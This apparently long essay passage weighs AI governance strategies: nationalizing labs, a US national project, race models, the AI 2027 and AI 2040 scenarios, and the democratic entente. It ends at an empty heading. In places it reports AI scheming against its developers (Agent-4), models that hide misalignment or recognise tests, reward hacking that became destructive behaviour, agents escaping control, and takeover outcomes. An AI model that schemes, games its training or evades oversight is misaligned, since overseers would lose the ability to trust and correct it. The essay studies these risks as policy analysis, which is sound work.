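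Still, some of what he predicted resembles what has happened. During its dispute with Anthropic in early 2026, the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act against the company. Around the same time, Sam Altman said that it "might be better if building AGI were a government project", according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*, though he didn't think it very likely. But the Pentagon wanted freer use of an existing product and wasn't trying to take charge of an intelligence explosion. President Trump has shown interest in government stakes, which Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026) mocks as hypocrisy, but these would give the government ownership while leaving the labs competing. The main forecast, that the project will start by the end of 2028, could still come true, but it would take a much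 bigger change in US policy than any so far.

### Public ownership without the race

Most people who now call for nationalization argue instead that a technology built from everyone's work, with this much influence over everyone's life, shouldn't belong to a few rich people. They write from outside the alignment field and usually say little about how to control a superintelligence.

Security technologist Schneier and his coauthor Sanders begin their case with the labs' finances. A frontier model costs a great deal to train and loses most of its value within months, when a better one appears. The best models behave similarly, which keeps prices down, and competitors give similar ones away. If OpenAI and Anthropic fail in the market, the plan in Schneier on Security would split each company in two. The researchers would work in a new national laboratory overseen by Congress, and the data centers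 would become a regulated utility, perhaps with local or regional owners, like public water or electricity. Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already run public AI labs.

If free models are nearly as good as the companies' own, the public wouldn't lose much when the companies failed, and some of the blog's readers said other firms could buy their assets. Schneier and Sanders would answer that the valuable part is the staff, who keep producing new ideas. But their plan could drive those people away, because it would cut staff pay to civil service levels and let anyone who objects leave.

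The journalist Spencer Ackerman wants to nationalize AI companies without waiting for a collapse. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) argues that AI is a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs and that the public should take it from them. After some readers took the column for a bailout plan, Ackerman (2026) explained in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* that the owners should get nothing. He calls this a question of sovereignty and suggests using the Defense Production Act.

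It isn't clear that the law lets the president confiscate a company, and the Constitution requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property. Washington Examiner's *Don't fall for Bernie Sanders's authoritarian AI power grab* raises the compensation objection to a milder plan, in which Senator Sanders would take half the equity of the major AI companies through a one-time tax. It estimates that half of the top seven companies' equity is worth around $2.5 trillion. Schneier and Nathan Sanders mostly avoid the problem because the government could buy the failed companies they have in mind cheaply.

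The public-interest writers and Aschenbrenner agree that a handful of executives shouldn't have sole command of something this powerful, and both Ackerman and Aschenbrenner make the comparison to weapons of mass destruction. They disagree about nearly everything that should follow, so a government that took over the labs for one side's reasons would disappoint the other. Aschenbrenner wants secrecy, while Schneier on Security wants the most important models to be open and transparent, which Aschenbrenner thinks would hand them to China. He wants the government to build superintelligence as fast as it safely can, while Schneier and Sanders call the goal of replacing humans with AGI fanciful and antisocial, and would spend less on training. Aschenbrenner also wants AI to become a defense project, while Ackerman wants to seize the companies partly because they are embedding themselves in the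 security state.

The left is split as well. Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that the public built AI and should own it, and that any bailout should mean nationalization. Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) replies that bosses want AI in order to cheapen labor, and that changing who owns it wouldn't stop them. An alignment researcher could similarly argue that government ownership wouldn't make a model controllable if its developers can't control it.

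Ackerman comes closest to the fears of AI safety researchers in quoting Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10 percent. But Ackerman also suspects that such forecasts are meant to inflate the companies' value, and wonders whether the labs are building an extinction machine, committing fraud, or both. The answer may not affect the decision to seize the labs, but it matters a great deal once the new owners have to choose whether to keep training the models.

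## Could a national project end the race at home and spend its lead on safety?

An AI company that expects a competitor to overtake it within weeks has a strong reason to skip safety work. Aschenbrenner hopes a government project would remove that reason. Once the American labs had merged, their only serious rivals would be abroad. If the project was far enough ahead of them, it could slow down at the most dangerous point, work on alignment, and still finish first.

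How much time a national project could spend on safety depends heavily on the size of its lead. Aschenbrenner thinks that with a two-month lead, the United States would have no margin for safety and would almost certainly rush through its own intelligence explosion for fear of China's. He thinks a two-year lead would let it take an extra six months for alignment research during the explosion and still keep most of its lead. If automated researchers sped up alignment research tenfold, as he expects them to do for algorithms, and were honest about their work, those six months would produce about five years of progress at today's pace.

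For a national project to work this way, the merger has to relieve the pressure to cut corners, and the people in charge then have to spend the time they gain on safety.

### What a lead is worth in a race

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a small mathematical model of the pressure to cut corners. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first, so any increase in safety slows a team by the same amount. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 whoever causes it, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't mind who succeeds, while a team with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

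Now take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the rival can win only by going below *s* − *d*. Outbidding the leader is therefore worth at most *s* − *d* to the rival, because that is the chance that its own AI would succeed. If the rival holds back, the leader wins and succeeds with probability *s*, and the rival values this at *s*(1 − *e*). So the rival holds back as long as

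*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − *d*,

which simplifies to *s* ≤ *d*/*e*. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without tempting the rival to outbid it, so it chooses *s* = *d*/*e*, or 1 if *d*/*e* is larger than 1.

With a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.1 and has a 90 percent chance of causing a disaster. If it tried 0.5 instead, the rival could win by dropping to just under 0.4, which would give the rival a nearly 40 percent chance of success instead of none. The leader would then cut its own safety, and both would continue until the leader reached 0.1 and the rival had no precautions left. If enmity is only 0.5, the leader can maintain a safety level of 0.2, which still leaves an 80 percent chance of disaster.

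Doubling the lead therefore does exactly as much good as halving the enmity. Pooling the country's chips and researchers in a national project should increase the lead (*d*), but it would probably also increase enmity (*e*) if China saw the project as a bid for military dominance.

Mergers do generally lower the risk of disaster in the model. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the formula of Armstrong and colleagues gives an 83 percent chance of disaster with five teams at maximum enmity, and 67 percent with two. At an enmity of 0.5, the figures are 67 and 42 percent. With fewer teams, the runner-up tends to be further behind, so the leader can be a little more careful. The percentages mean little, because they depend on how much speed a team gains by skimping on safety. If differences in capability matter four times as much, the figure for two teams at maximum enmity falls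 from 67 to 23 percent.

But merging the American labs helps only if the closest competitor is American. Suppose the best American lab has a capability of 1, the second-best has 0.95, and the best Chinese lab has 0.8. Enmity is 0.5 between the American labs and 1 between them and the Chinese lab. (The original model gives every team the same enmity.) The American competitor limits the leader's safety to 0.1, which is the lead of 0.05 divided by the enmity of 0.5, while the Chinese lab would limit it only to 0.2. A merger therefore doubles the leader's safety. If the Chinese lab is also at 0.95, it limits the leader's safety to 0.05, and a merger at home doesn't raise that limit unless pooling resources makes the merged project more capable.

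Armstrong and his coauthors found, to their surprise, that information about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. If two teams at maximum enmity know nothing about their own or each other's capabilities, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent instead of 67 percent. But Armstrong and his coauthors also note that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust that an agreement needs, so this result does not necessarily favor a secret project.

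The model leaves out a lot. Armstrong and colleagues mention that real teams have only a fuzzy idea of each other's capabilities and of how safe their own work is, and that a real race unfolds over time. A lead in the model is a gap in ability, so the model can't represent a six-month pause. It also omits theft from the leader and sabotage. Commenters on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, suggested adding a government regulator and pointed out that developers may need some safety just to make their systems work. The model also assumes that a team knowingly accepts a 90 percent chance of disaster, while real developers who cut corners are more likely to believe that the danger is small.

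### How a project might spend its lead

*AI 2027* (2025), a fictional scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, describes one way to end the race at home and spend the lead on safety. A company called OpenBrain is two months ahead of its Chinese rival, DeepCent, when its safety researchers find signs that its best model, Agent-4, is working against them. A committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to keep using the model. The story then splits into two endings, and in the "slowdown" ending the committee votes 6–4 to slow down.

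OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory through which copies of Agent-4 communicate, and brings in several dozen outside alignment experts. They question isolated copies of the model and get contradictory answers about its past research, which gives them enough evidence to shut it down. Then they build a weaker model, Safer-1, that reasons in English. It speeds up AI research by a factor of 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4. It's still misaligned, but people can catch it plotting because they can read its reasoning. The researchers use it to try many training methods, check which ones instill the intended goals, and have an aligned successor by January 2028.

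This uses up the whole lead, and by December 2027 DeepCent has caught up. OpenBrain recovers through a merger that the president arranges in November, using the Defense Production Act to shut down the AGI projects of the five next-best American companies and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute from 20 to 50 percent, five times DeepCent's share, and OpenBrain slowly pulls ahead again. The merger comes after the decision to slow down and makes up for the lost lead, whereas Aschenbrenner wants the labs to combine well before the crisis. It also depends on unusually cooperative executives, who don't sue, accept token payments for their chips, and get seats in the new leadership in return.

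Humans stay in control of the AI in this ending, but only through a small committee of executives and officials. The writers say they don't recommend it as a plan. They wrote the version that seemed most likely to keep humans in control from that starting point, and they assumed the new training method would work, so the scenario isn't evidence that a few months are enough. It's more useful as an account of what a pause would require and where the project might find the resources.

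The AI Futures Project offered its actual recommendation a year later in *AI 2040* (2026), which includes a range of plans. Its coauthors include Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organization Redwood Research. Kokotajlo explained the plans in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026). Under Plan D, companies race through the intelligence explosion as fast as they can. Under Plan C, the United States "burns the lead" by regulating its companies, but never slows them by more than a few months, because otherwise China would win. Plan B adds sabotage of Chinese AI to gain more time. Plan A is a verified deal with China that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, and Plan S shuts down development altogether.

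Plan A involves a much longer pause than a national lead could provide. As Scott Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), both countries inspect each other's data centers and jointly raise a ceiling on AI capabilities, stopping in the mid-2030s at roughly the level of the best human experts. They then put huge numbers of these AIs to work on alignment in guarded data centers, where AIs from other companies and countries watch them. Existing companies still do the training. A reader replying to the AI Futures Project's announcement found this unrealistic, arguing that a government that took superintelligence seriously would take over the companies, and that private ownership was incompatible with a deal with China. But the inspections cover chips and data centers, and it's hard to see why private ownership of these would make inspections fail.

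Plan C is the closest to Aschenbrenner's idea. Greenblatt and his coauthor Thomas Larsen wrote a rough roadmap for it, which *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarizes. They assume that a responsible company leads by one to twelve months. The company keeps improving its AIs until they are capable enough to take over AI research and the safety work that goes with it. Then it pauses and spends most of its lead making those AIs trustworthy enough to be given that work.

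The company waits to pause because better AIs get more safety work done per month and studying them teaches researchers more about the systems that will matter. It also keeps part of its lead, because the AIs that take over the work will need time to be careful too, and they will still have competitors even if the pause succeeds. They might share a low-overhead alignment method with those competitors, outrun them, or stop them through regulation, a deal or sabotage.

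Greenblatt and Larsen say that the most likely outcome of Plan C is arguably a takeover by misaligned AI. They recommend the plan only as a way to use limited time well. Greenblatt and Larsen have thought hard about how to use a lead, so their pessimism should worry supporters of a national project. The roadmap would also suit a government that regulated its companies as strictly as it could without losing to China, so in principle the United States could use its lead for safety without nationalizing any company.

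### Would a merger reduce the pressure?

The best domestic alternative is to keep several labs and make them all slow down together. In Forethought's analysis of a single Western project, Hadshar and Davidson consider it pretty feasible for regulation to curb the worst effects of racing between Western labs. If a rule forces every lab to pause at the same point, none of them loses its position. According to 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo's wish list for Washington includes a limit of this kind, under which companies might have to use 80 percent of their compute to serve customers and only 20 percent for research.

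Aschenbrenner would reply that regulators can't keep up during an intelligence explosion. A regulator has to set its thresholds in advance and rely on what companies report, while the head of a single project can see the results and stop a training run the same day. A merger therefore helps most when nobody knows beforehand what the warning sign will look like. In calmer periods, a rule on compute could provide many of the same benefits and would be easier to reverse. Teams inside a merged project might also still race each other.

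Merging the labs would also remove some pressure in favor of safety. Forethought points out that competing labs have reasons to scrutinize each other's systems, publish safety research that makes them look responsible, and build safer products when customers can tell the difference. Customers can tell when an AI agent deletes their files, but not whether a model that behaves well is waiting for an opportunity to behave badly, which is the failure a pause would be meant to address. Rival labs might detect this in each other's models, but only with much more access than companies normally give competitors. So competition probably improves everyday reliability more than it helps prevent a loss of control.

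### Would the lead survive?

Pooling American compute could speed up American AI, which might make the race safer because a country with a longer lead has more room to slow down later. Forethought lists several reasons this might not happen. A centralized project would probably be more bureaucratic, and having fewer projects could mean fewer new ideas. China might centralize its own development in response, perhaps more efficiently, or try to obstruct the American project, for example by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips come from. Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that racing between the two countries would intensify.

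The reply is that China might do all this anyway. In *AI 2027*, China concentrates its AI work in one secure zone before the president merges the American labs. American restraint would gain nothing if Chinese leaders would do this on their own once superintelligence looked close. But if they would do it mainly out of fear of an American project, starting one early would lose some of the lead it was meant to protect. Nobody has good evidence about which is true, and the answer depends partly on whether China is racing at all.

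Theft could erase the lead even if China doesn't speed up. If a rival copies the project's weights on the day it pauses, a year's lead disappears, and the rival can pull ahead while the project stands still. Forethought expects that a single project would be harder to steal from, but that rivals would also try harder and perhaps earlier. Some weaknesses would remain after any merger. A government project would still have to buy data center components, and *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that the United States relies on Chinese manufacturers for key components, many of which they could compromise.

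On the other hand, a rival that depends on copying can't easily overtake the country it copies. Kokotajlo argues in the interview with 80,000 Hours that Chinese progress depends largely on American progress, so slowing the United States would slow China too. He now thinks Washington should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. Greenblatt and Larsen's roadmap similarly argues that if security is bad and China advances mostly through leaked models and algorithms, an early slowdown is "basically free", and American companies could go at the pace China would manage alone (*Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*).

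A country could slow down early with mediocre security, but this works only until the rival copies an AI that can do AI research. Plan C pauses at that level of capability, so the country would need excellent security before the pause. The security argument for a national project holds up fairly well, although the government could also impose the same security on private labs.

### Would anyone choose to pause?

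A president in command of one project could halt it with an order, whereas halting five independent labs would take a law or five agreements. But Forethought notes that a project founded to beat China might find it politically harder to slow down, even with a longer lead.

In the other ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. By November, DeepCent is three months behind, and China's leader, frightened of both American power and misaligned AI, offers unprecedented concessions for a treaty to pause. The company's leaders ask the president, "Why stop when we are winning?" and the race continues until AI kills nearly everyone. The longer lead makes them less willing to stop, but Aschenbrenner's argument depends on the opposite. Even in the happier ending, the president regains a lead and chooses to race instead of making a deal, and some researchers beg in vain for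 more time just as superintelligence arrives.

These presidents are invented, and a real one would have a selfish reason to fear losing control of the most powerful system in the country. Intelligence agencies might also persuade a president when a company's safety team could not. Officials might commit in advance to pause if a system failed certain tests, although they could abandon that commitment later. Greenblatt and Larsen assume a leadership that is willing to make large sacrifices to delay for several months but is still biased toward going ahead. They expect something much less reasonable in practice.

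### Would the pause be long enough?

Aschenbrenner's six months look short to many people who work on alignment. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that solving alignment would probably take more than a year, and that expecting to do it in three months was crazy. Some failures would stay hidden, because a misaligned AI that understood its situation could behave well until it no longer had to. The company would probably also have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, and perhaps restart some training runs with a different design. He doubted that humans working alone could solve alignment even in a decade. In his own scenario from the previous year, OpenBrain produces an aligned model about three months after the vote, so he clearly doesn't regard that ending as typical.

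He was more hopeful about a project that first produced trustworthy AIs at roughly human level, because a billion of them thinking a hundred times faster than people could plausibly solve the remaining problems in a few years. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, doubts even that. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that humans who worked with AIs on alignment would probably converge on wrong answers. If Soares is right, more time helps mainly by giving people a chance to notice the errors and stop.

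Someone who thinks alignment is easier can accept all of this and still value a short pause. Nobody knows how long the work will take, so even three months might be enough, and an extra month would be useful at almost any level of difficulty. But the size of the benefit depends on that unknown difficulty, while a national project would have its drawbacks regardless. The project might look worthwhile with a two-year lead, but by 2026 Chinese competitors seemed to be only months behind, as in Plan C.

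A country that needs years for safety work would have to get most of that time from something other than its lead. The AI Futures Project would get it through a deal with China, but estimates only a 5 to 20 percent chance that something like Plan A will happen. Even if it does, Kokotajlo sees about a 15 percent risk of total catastrophe. Greenblatt and Larsen suggest using part of a short lead to make a deal more likely. The leading project could have its AIs develop methods for verifying an agreement and demonstrations of the danger that might persuade governments to negotiate one.

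## Should a coalition of democracies try to win the race?

A country can keep a lead in AI without merging its labs. Under the entente strategy, private companies in democratic countries build powerful AI quickly, and their governments make it hard for everyone else to catch up. Its best-known advocate is Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who worries that AI could escape human control and that a dictatorship could use it to stay in power forever.

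### What the coalition would do

Amodei described the strategy in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would secure its AI supply chain, scale up its systems quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use AI to achieve military superiority, and it would offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported its plan to promote democracy. As more of the world joined, the worst adversaries would become isolated, and eventually they would be better off accepting the same bargain and no longer competing. Amodei hoped this could lead to an "eternal 1991", in which democracies permanently keep the advantage they had when the Soviet Union collapsed.

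Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, wrote *The Hopium Wars* (2024) to attack the strategy. He attributes the strategy's name to both Amodei and the RAND Corporation, and says other people privately call it "hegemony" or "crush China".

Under the entente strategy, companies still own and build the models. The government restricts exports, catches smugglers and buys AI for its armed forces, but does not nationalize the companies. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wants companies in democracies to keep competing under a common legal framework. In June he added, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that AI will soon be too powerful to entrust fully to either governments or companies. Aschenbrenner agrees that democracies must lead and also wants a coalition of allies, but he would put the American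 part of the work into a single government-led project.

Private ownership of the labs might not survive if Amodei is right about the technology. He thinks AI may matter even more to geopolitics than nuclear weapons did, and governments don't let private companies own nuclear weapons. He accepts that the most powerful systems may come to resemble weaponizable nuclear material, and that governments may then need much more aggressive rules. He doesn't say whether those rules would leave the labs in private hands.

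### From scaling quickly to slowing down

In the January essay, Amodei explained why he fears an authoritarian lead. Like Aschenbrenner, he expects AI to let dictators rule without relying on people who might refuse their orders. A balance of power between several countries with advanced AI wouldn't solve this, because each government could still repress its own population, which would have no comparable AI to defend itself with. He also thinks AI that builds better AI could give the leading country a runaway advantage.

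Amodei thinks blocking chip sales to China may be the most important single measure. Officials who defend the sales say this trade spreads American technology around the world. He compares this to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing made the missile casings.

The January essay also argues that if chip controls delay the autocracies by a few years, democracies can use that time to build AI more carefully and still finish comfortably ahead. This is close to Aschenbrenner's plan for using a national lead, but with regulation instead of a merger. Amodei rejected any larger slowdown as "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if every company in the democratic world stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going, and nobody has a meaningful way to make them stop.

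In May 2026, Anthropic published two scenarios for 2028. In one, the US government stops Chinese labs from smuggling chips, renting chips in foreign data centers, and training their models on the outputs of American ones. Democracies gain a lead of a year or more and write the rules for AI. In the other, the US government does little and Chinese labs stay close behind. Companies in both countries then feel pressure to release models without careful testing, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of losing the race.

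Anthropic dislikes the word "race" for this contest because it suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good. This objection is hard to reconcile with Amodei's worry about a runaway advantage. If nobody can catch a country whose AI has started to improve itself, the start of self-improvement is more or less a finish line. If others can catch up, a democracy could survive falling behind for a while, and the case for hurrying is weaker.

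By June 2026 Amodei was proposing a more open coalition, in which sovereign states would share chips, coordinate their safety rules and defend one another, for example with AI-powered drones. Members would have to reject AI-powered repression. The coalition would start with democracies and then admit less obvious partners that met its standards, ideally until every country had joined.

On September 12, Amodei called on AI companies to slow down, warning that large numbers of AI agents might escape control and overrun the internet, perhaps within six months (CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns*). A few days earlier, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" (The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026)). Sam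 Altman of OpenAI agreed that development needed to slow down (ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026)).

This is very different from "scaling quickly", which was part of the original strategy, though it may not contradict the rest. The January essay already allowed for a "slight moderation" in pace, which the lead over China would make possible, so someone could support both the slowdown and the chip controls. But if the danger really is six months away, a lead that takes years of export controls to build will come too late to help.

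### The suicide race

Tegmark argues that a race to AGI is a suicide race, in which both sides lose massively if either one finishes, unlike an ordinary arms race, which leaves the winner better off than the loser. If the West adopts the entente strategy, he says, China will almost certainly respond with its own version, and both sides will then cut corners on safety. He thinks people are closer to building AGI than to controlling it, so whichever country builds it first will lose control of it.

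The argument depends mostly on its last step. Tegmark thinks that much of what companies call alignment only trains a model not to say bad things, rather than not to want them. He expects the first AGI to be a hybrid of language models, memory, code and other tools, and he considers research on controlling such hybrids extremely primitive. He challenges anyone who disagrees to publish a plan. He argues that a company claiming to have a secret plan is lying, because a company with a real one would publish it, preferring that a competitor build a controllable AGI than that machines take over.

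That last argument is incomplete. A company might keep its methods secret because they would also make a competitor's AI more capable, or because it expects to win. But it is fair to ask people who want to build AGI quickly for a plan.

Tegmark's alternative is tool AI, which he defines as controllable AI that helps people accomplish specific goals. His examples include self-driving cars, medical research and today's military AI. Each country would set safety standards for AI, as it already does for drugs and airplanes, and would allow every tool that met them. AGI would have to wait until its developers could show with numbers that they could control it. Regulators already require such numbers for jet engines, whose failure rate, according to Tegmark, must be below 0.0001 percent per hour. The standards for AGI would cover development as well as sale, since an uncontrollable system could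 do harm before anyone bought it.

He thinks the United States and China would each adopt such standards out of self-interest, without a treaty. They would then have a reason to harmonize their rules and pressure other countries to follow them, so that companies couldn't move somewhere with a weak government.

The line between tool AI and AGI is hard to draw. Tegmark wrote in 2024 that AGI would add little for now beyond what tool AI could deliver. Since then, the most useful systems have been general ones. By June 2026, according to Amodei, AI models were writing most of the code at the major AI companies. Such a model is a tool by Tegmark's definition if its developers can control it, but it also speeds up the research that leads to AGI. Regulators would have to decide which uses of the same model to allow, and a country that stopped short of AGI would give up more than his examples suggest.

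### Three versions of the game

Whether a country should hold back depends on what it expects to happen if it wins. Suppose the United States and China each decide whether to race to superintelligence or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 8. If both race, each has an even chance of winning. A winner that can control its superintelligence gets 10, and the loser gets 2 because it has to live under a dominant rival. If the winner loses control, both get 0.

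These values are invented, but they make it possible to vary only *p*, the probability that the winner controls what it builds. If *p* is 1, the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each cell gives the American payoff first and the Chinese payoff second.

| Prisoner's dilemma (*p* = 1) | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 8, 8 | 2, 10 |
| US races | 10, 2 | 6, 6 |

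By racing, the United States gets 10 instead of 8 if China holds back, and 6 instead of 2 if China races. The same is true for China, so both race and get 6, although each would get 8 if both held back. Promising to hold back doesn't help, because each side gains by breaking the promise. Amodei described the situation roughly this way in January, when he wrote that authoritarian countries would keep going if the democracies stopped.

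Tegmark's suicide race is what remains if *p* is 0.

| Suicide race (*p* = 0) | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 8, 8 | 0, 0 |
| US races | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

In Tegmark's argument, racing gains a government nothing, even if its rival races. The argument doesn't depend on a treaty, because a government that believes the numbers has reason to hold back whether or not it trusts the other side to do the same. But holding back alone wouldn't protect it, because a Chinese failure would be just as fatal as an American one. One reader replied to his essay that the only winning move is "agreement", which is quite different from one government refusing to race.

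The reader's point matters more when the winner has some chance of staying in control. With *p* at 0.5, the result is a trust dilemma, or stag hunt.

| Trust dilemma (*p* = 0.5) | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 8, 8 | 1, 5 |
| US races | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

Each country now prefers to hold back if the other does, since 8 is more than 5, but prefers to race if the other races, since 3 is more than 1. Neither wants to cheat on a working agreement, but each needs good evidence that the other isn't racing.

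In *The Manhattan Trap*, a January 2025 paper, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argued that the two countries are really in this game. People who want the United States to race usually assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions and argue that they make a race self-defeating. A rival that expects to lose has a reason to attack first. Racing also makes a loss of control more likely, and whoever commands the winning system might use it against democracy at home. They conclude that each country should prefer that nobody builds superintelligence, as long as it can check that the other isn't building it either.

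In these tables, racing against a country that holds back is worth 10*p*, which is more than 8 only if *p* is above 0.8. Above that point the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and below it a trust dilemma. The amount of trust a country needs also depends on *p*. If the rival holds back with probability *t*, holding back is worth 8*t* + 2*p*(1 − *t*) and racing is worth 10*pt* + 6*p*(1 − *t*). Holding back is therefore better when

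*t* > 4*p* / (8 − 6*p*).

If the winner of the race has a 10 percent chance of staying in control of its AI, a country should hold back even if it thinks its rival is only about 5 percent likely to do the same. If the winner's chance is 50 percent, the country should hold back only if it thinks its rival is at least 40 percent likely to do so, and if the winner's chance is 70 percent, that threshold rises to 74 percent. People who think alignment is fairly easy therefore need much better inspections before a deal makes sense to them, and it would be unfair to call them reckless for asking for those inspections.

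The other values matter too. Someone might value mutual restraint at 5 instead of 8 because they think it would leave the Chinese Communist Party free to perfect its surveillance state with existing AI. They would then race against a country that held back whenever *p* was above 0.5. Another commenter on Tegmark's essay suspected that this is the real disagreement. The commenter put Amodei's estimate of doom at 5 to 25 percent and guessed that he sees a 50 to 75 percent chance of permanent authoritarianism if nobody intervenes. If those guesses are roughly right, Amodei could accept the whole analysis and still want to race.

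In *Against racing to AGI*, a 2025 preprint, the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute how much a country would gain by winning the race. They argue that racing isn't in any country's self-interest, because it would raise the risk of nuclear instability and make safety research less effective, and the winner might not be able to dominate the losers completely. They think international cooperation, perhaps with carefully designed deterrence, could provide most of the benefits at much less risk. If a controlled win is worth 9 instead of 10, racing against a country that holds back is worthwhile only when *p* is above 0.89.

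Katzke and Futerman assume that the winner would gain a decisive advantage, while Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt it, so the two papers' arguments can't simply be combined. Together they still pose a problem for supporters of a race, because rivals would have strong reason to prevent a decisive advantage by force, and there is less to win if the advantage isn't decisive.

The tables also overstate the case for racing, because they give the winner the same chance of staying in control whether or not anyone else is racing. Competition may lower that chance, as it does in the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. If it cut the chance to less than a third of what a lone developer would have, a country would do better to let its rival win than to race. For example, if a lone Chinese project would stay in control 60 percent of the time but the winner of a contested race only 15 percent,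 holding back is worth 1.2 to the United States and racing only 0.9. It's hard to imagine a president acting on this, and someone who considers Chinese dominance as bad as extinction would reject it.

### Would the winner stay in control?

Amodei mainly replies that Tegmark is too pessimistic about control. He doesn't think misalignment is inevitable, or even probable from first principles. According to the classic argument, an AI trained to achieve many different goals will learn to seek power, because power helps with nearly all of them. Amodei objects that real models don't single-mindedly pursue one goal. He thinks they pick up a wide range of humanlike characters from their training text, and that later training mostly selects among these characters. He also thinks that people who don't build AI every day overestimate how well anyone can predict its behavior from theory.

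Amodei admits that a lot can go wrong. In one experiment, Anthropic trained Claude in environments where it could cheat on its tasks, and told it not to. Claude cheated, and then became destructive in other ways, as if it had taken on the character of a bad person. The researchers fixed this by telling the model that cheating was welcome because it would help them understand the environments. Their success gives Amodei some support, but they found the failure only after it had happened, which would be too late with a superintelligence that could resist correction. Amodei also acknowledges that models can sometimes recognize a test, which makes such failures harder to find.

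Amodei also has something like the plan Tegmark asked for. Anthropic trains its models on a written constitution of values, looks inside them for signs of deception, monitors them in use and publishes the problems it finds. Amodei calls the odds good. But he describes training an AI to follow instructions as "more an art than a science", and none of these methods yields a failure rate like the one regulators require for a jet engine. He and Tegmark can't settle their disagreement by measuring *p*, because nobody knows how.

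The entente's supporters can also argue that *p* depends on who wins. Anthropic notes that only 3 of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. In a US government test, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to bypass its safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. This is good evidence that American labs do more to prevent misuse, but it is little evidence about loss of control, because a model can refuse every request for a weapon and still pursue goals of its own.

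### Talking from a position of strength

Anthropic supports safety talks with Chinese experts and thinks they are most likely to succeed when the United States is far ahead. A large lead would give Washington more to offer and more influence over safety in China. It would also reassure American officials that they could adopt a careful policy without losing the race.

This strategy makes sense in a prisoner's dilemma, because the weaker side won't restrain itself without a reason to. It could backfire in a trust dilemma, where China would have to believe that the United States would also hold back, even while the United States was cutting off China's chip supply and building a superior army. The 2024 version of the strategy offered adversaries a share of the benefits if they gave up and a superior foe if they didn't. It did not offer mutual restraint, so Chinese leaders might reasonably take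 it as a demand for surrender. A lead can also make whoever holds it less willing to negotiate, as it does in the bleaker ending of *AI 2027*.

On the other hand, China has less reason to negotiate over a technology if it expects to catch up anyway. Washington might find it easier to bargain if it had a lead and explicitly offered to use it for a mutual slowdown than if it had dominance or parity. Amodei's call for a slowdown is a step toward such an offer, but he addressed it to companies.

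Jordan Ryan, who writes for the Toda Peace Institute, objects to limiting the coalition to democracies. In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (2026), Ryan points out that a pathogen designed with AI or an AI that escapes control would harm members and outsiders alike. Inspectors need access to the sources of danger, many of which will be outside the coalition. Countries are also more likely to follow rules they helped write. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspection system included rivals as well as friends, and Ryan wants the United Nations to start designing something similar for AI. Ryan concedes that this could fail. In 2001, the United States walked away from a draft inspection system for biological weapons after a decade of work.

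Supporters of the entente could answer that other countries can join, and that an exclusive group of chipmaking countries has more power over AI than a UN assembly does. But Amodei's conditions for joining include giving up AI-powered repression, which the Chinese government is unlikely to accept. China would probably be the last country to join, even though its cooperation matters most for preventing a loss of control.

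Others doubt that the United States deserves the role. An article in Current Affairs, a left-wing magazine, attacked Amodei's picture of good democracies facing bad autocracies, arguing that he is strengthening a military that had just invaded another country. Amodei shares some of this worry. He ranks democracies with advanced AI second only to the Chinese Communist Party on his list of possible abusers, and he wants a ban on using AI for domestic mass surveillance or propaganda. The risk that such limits would fail applies to the entente as much as to a national project, since both arm the same government.

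### The split among people who fear AI

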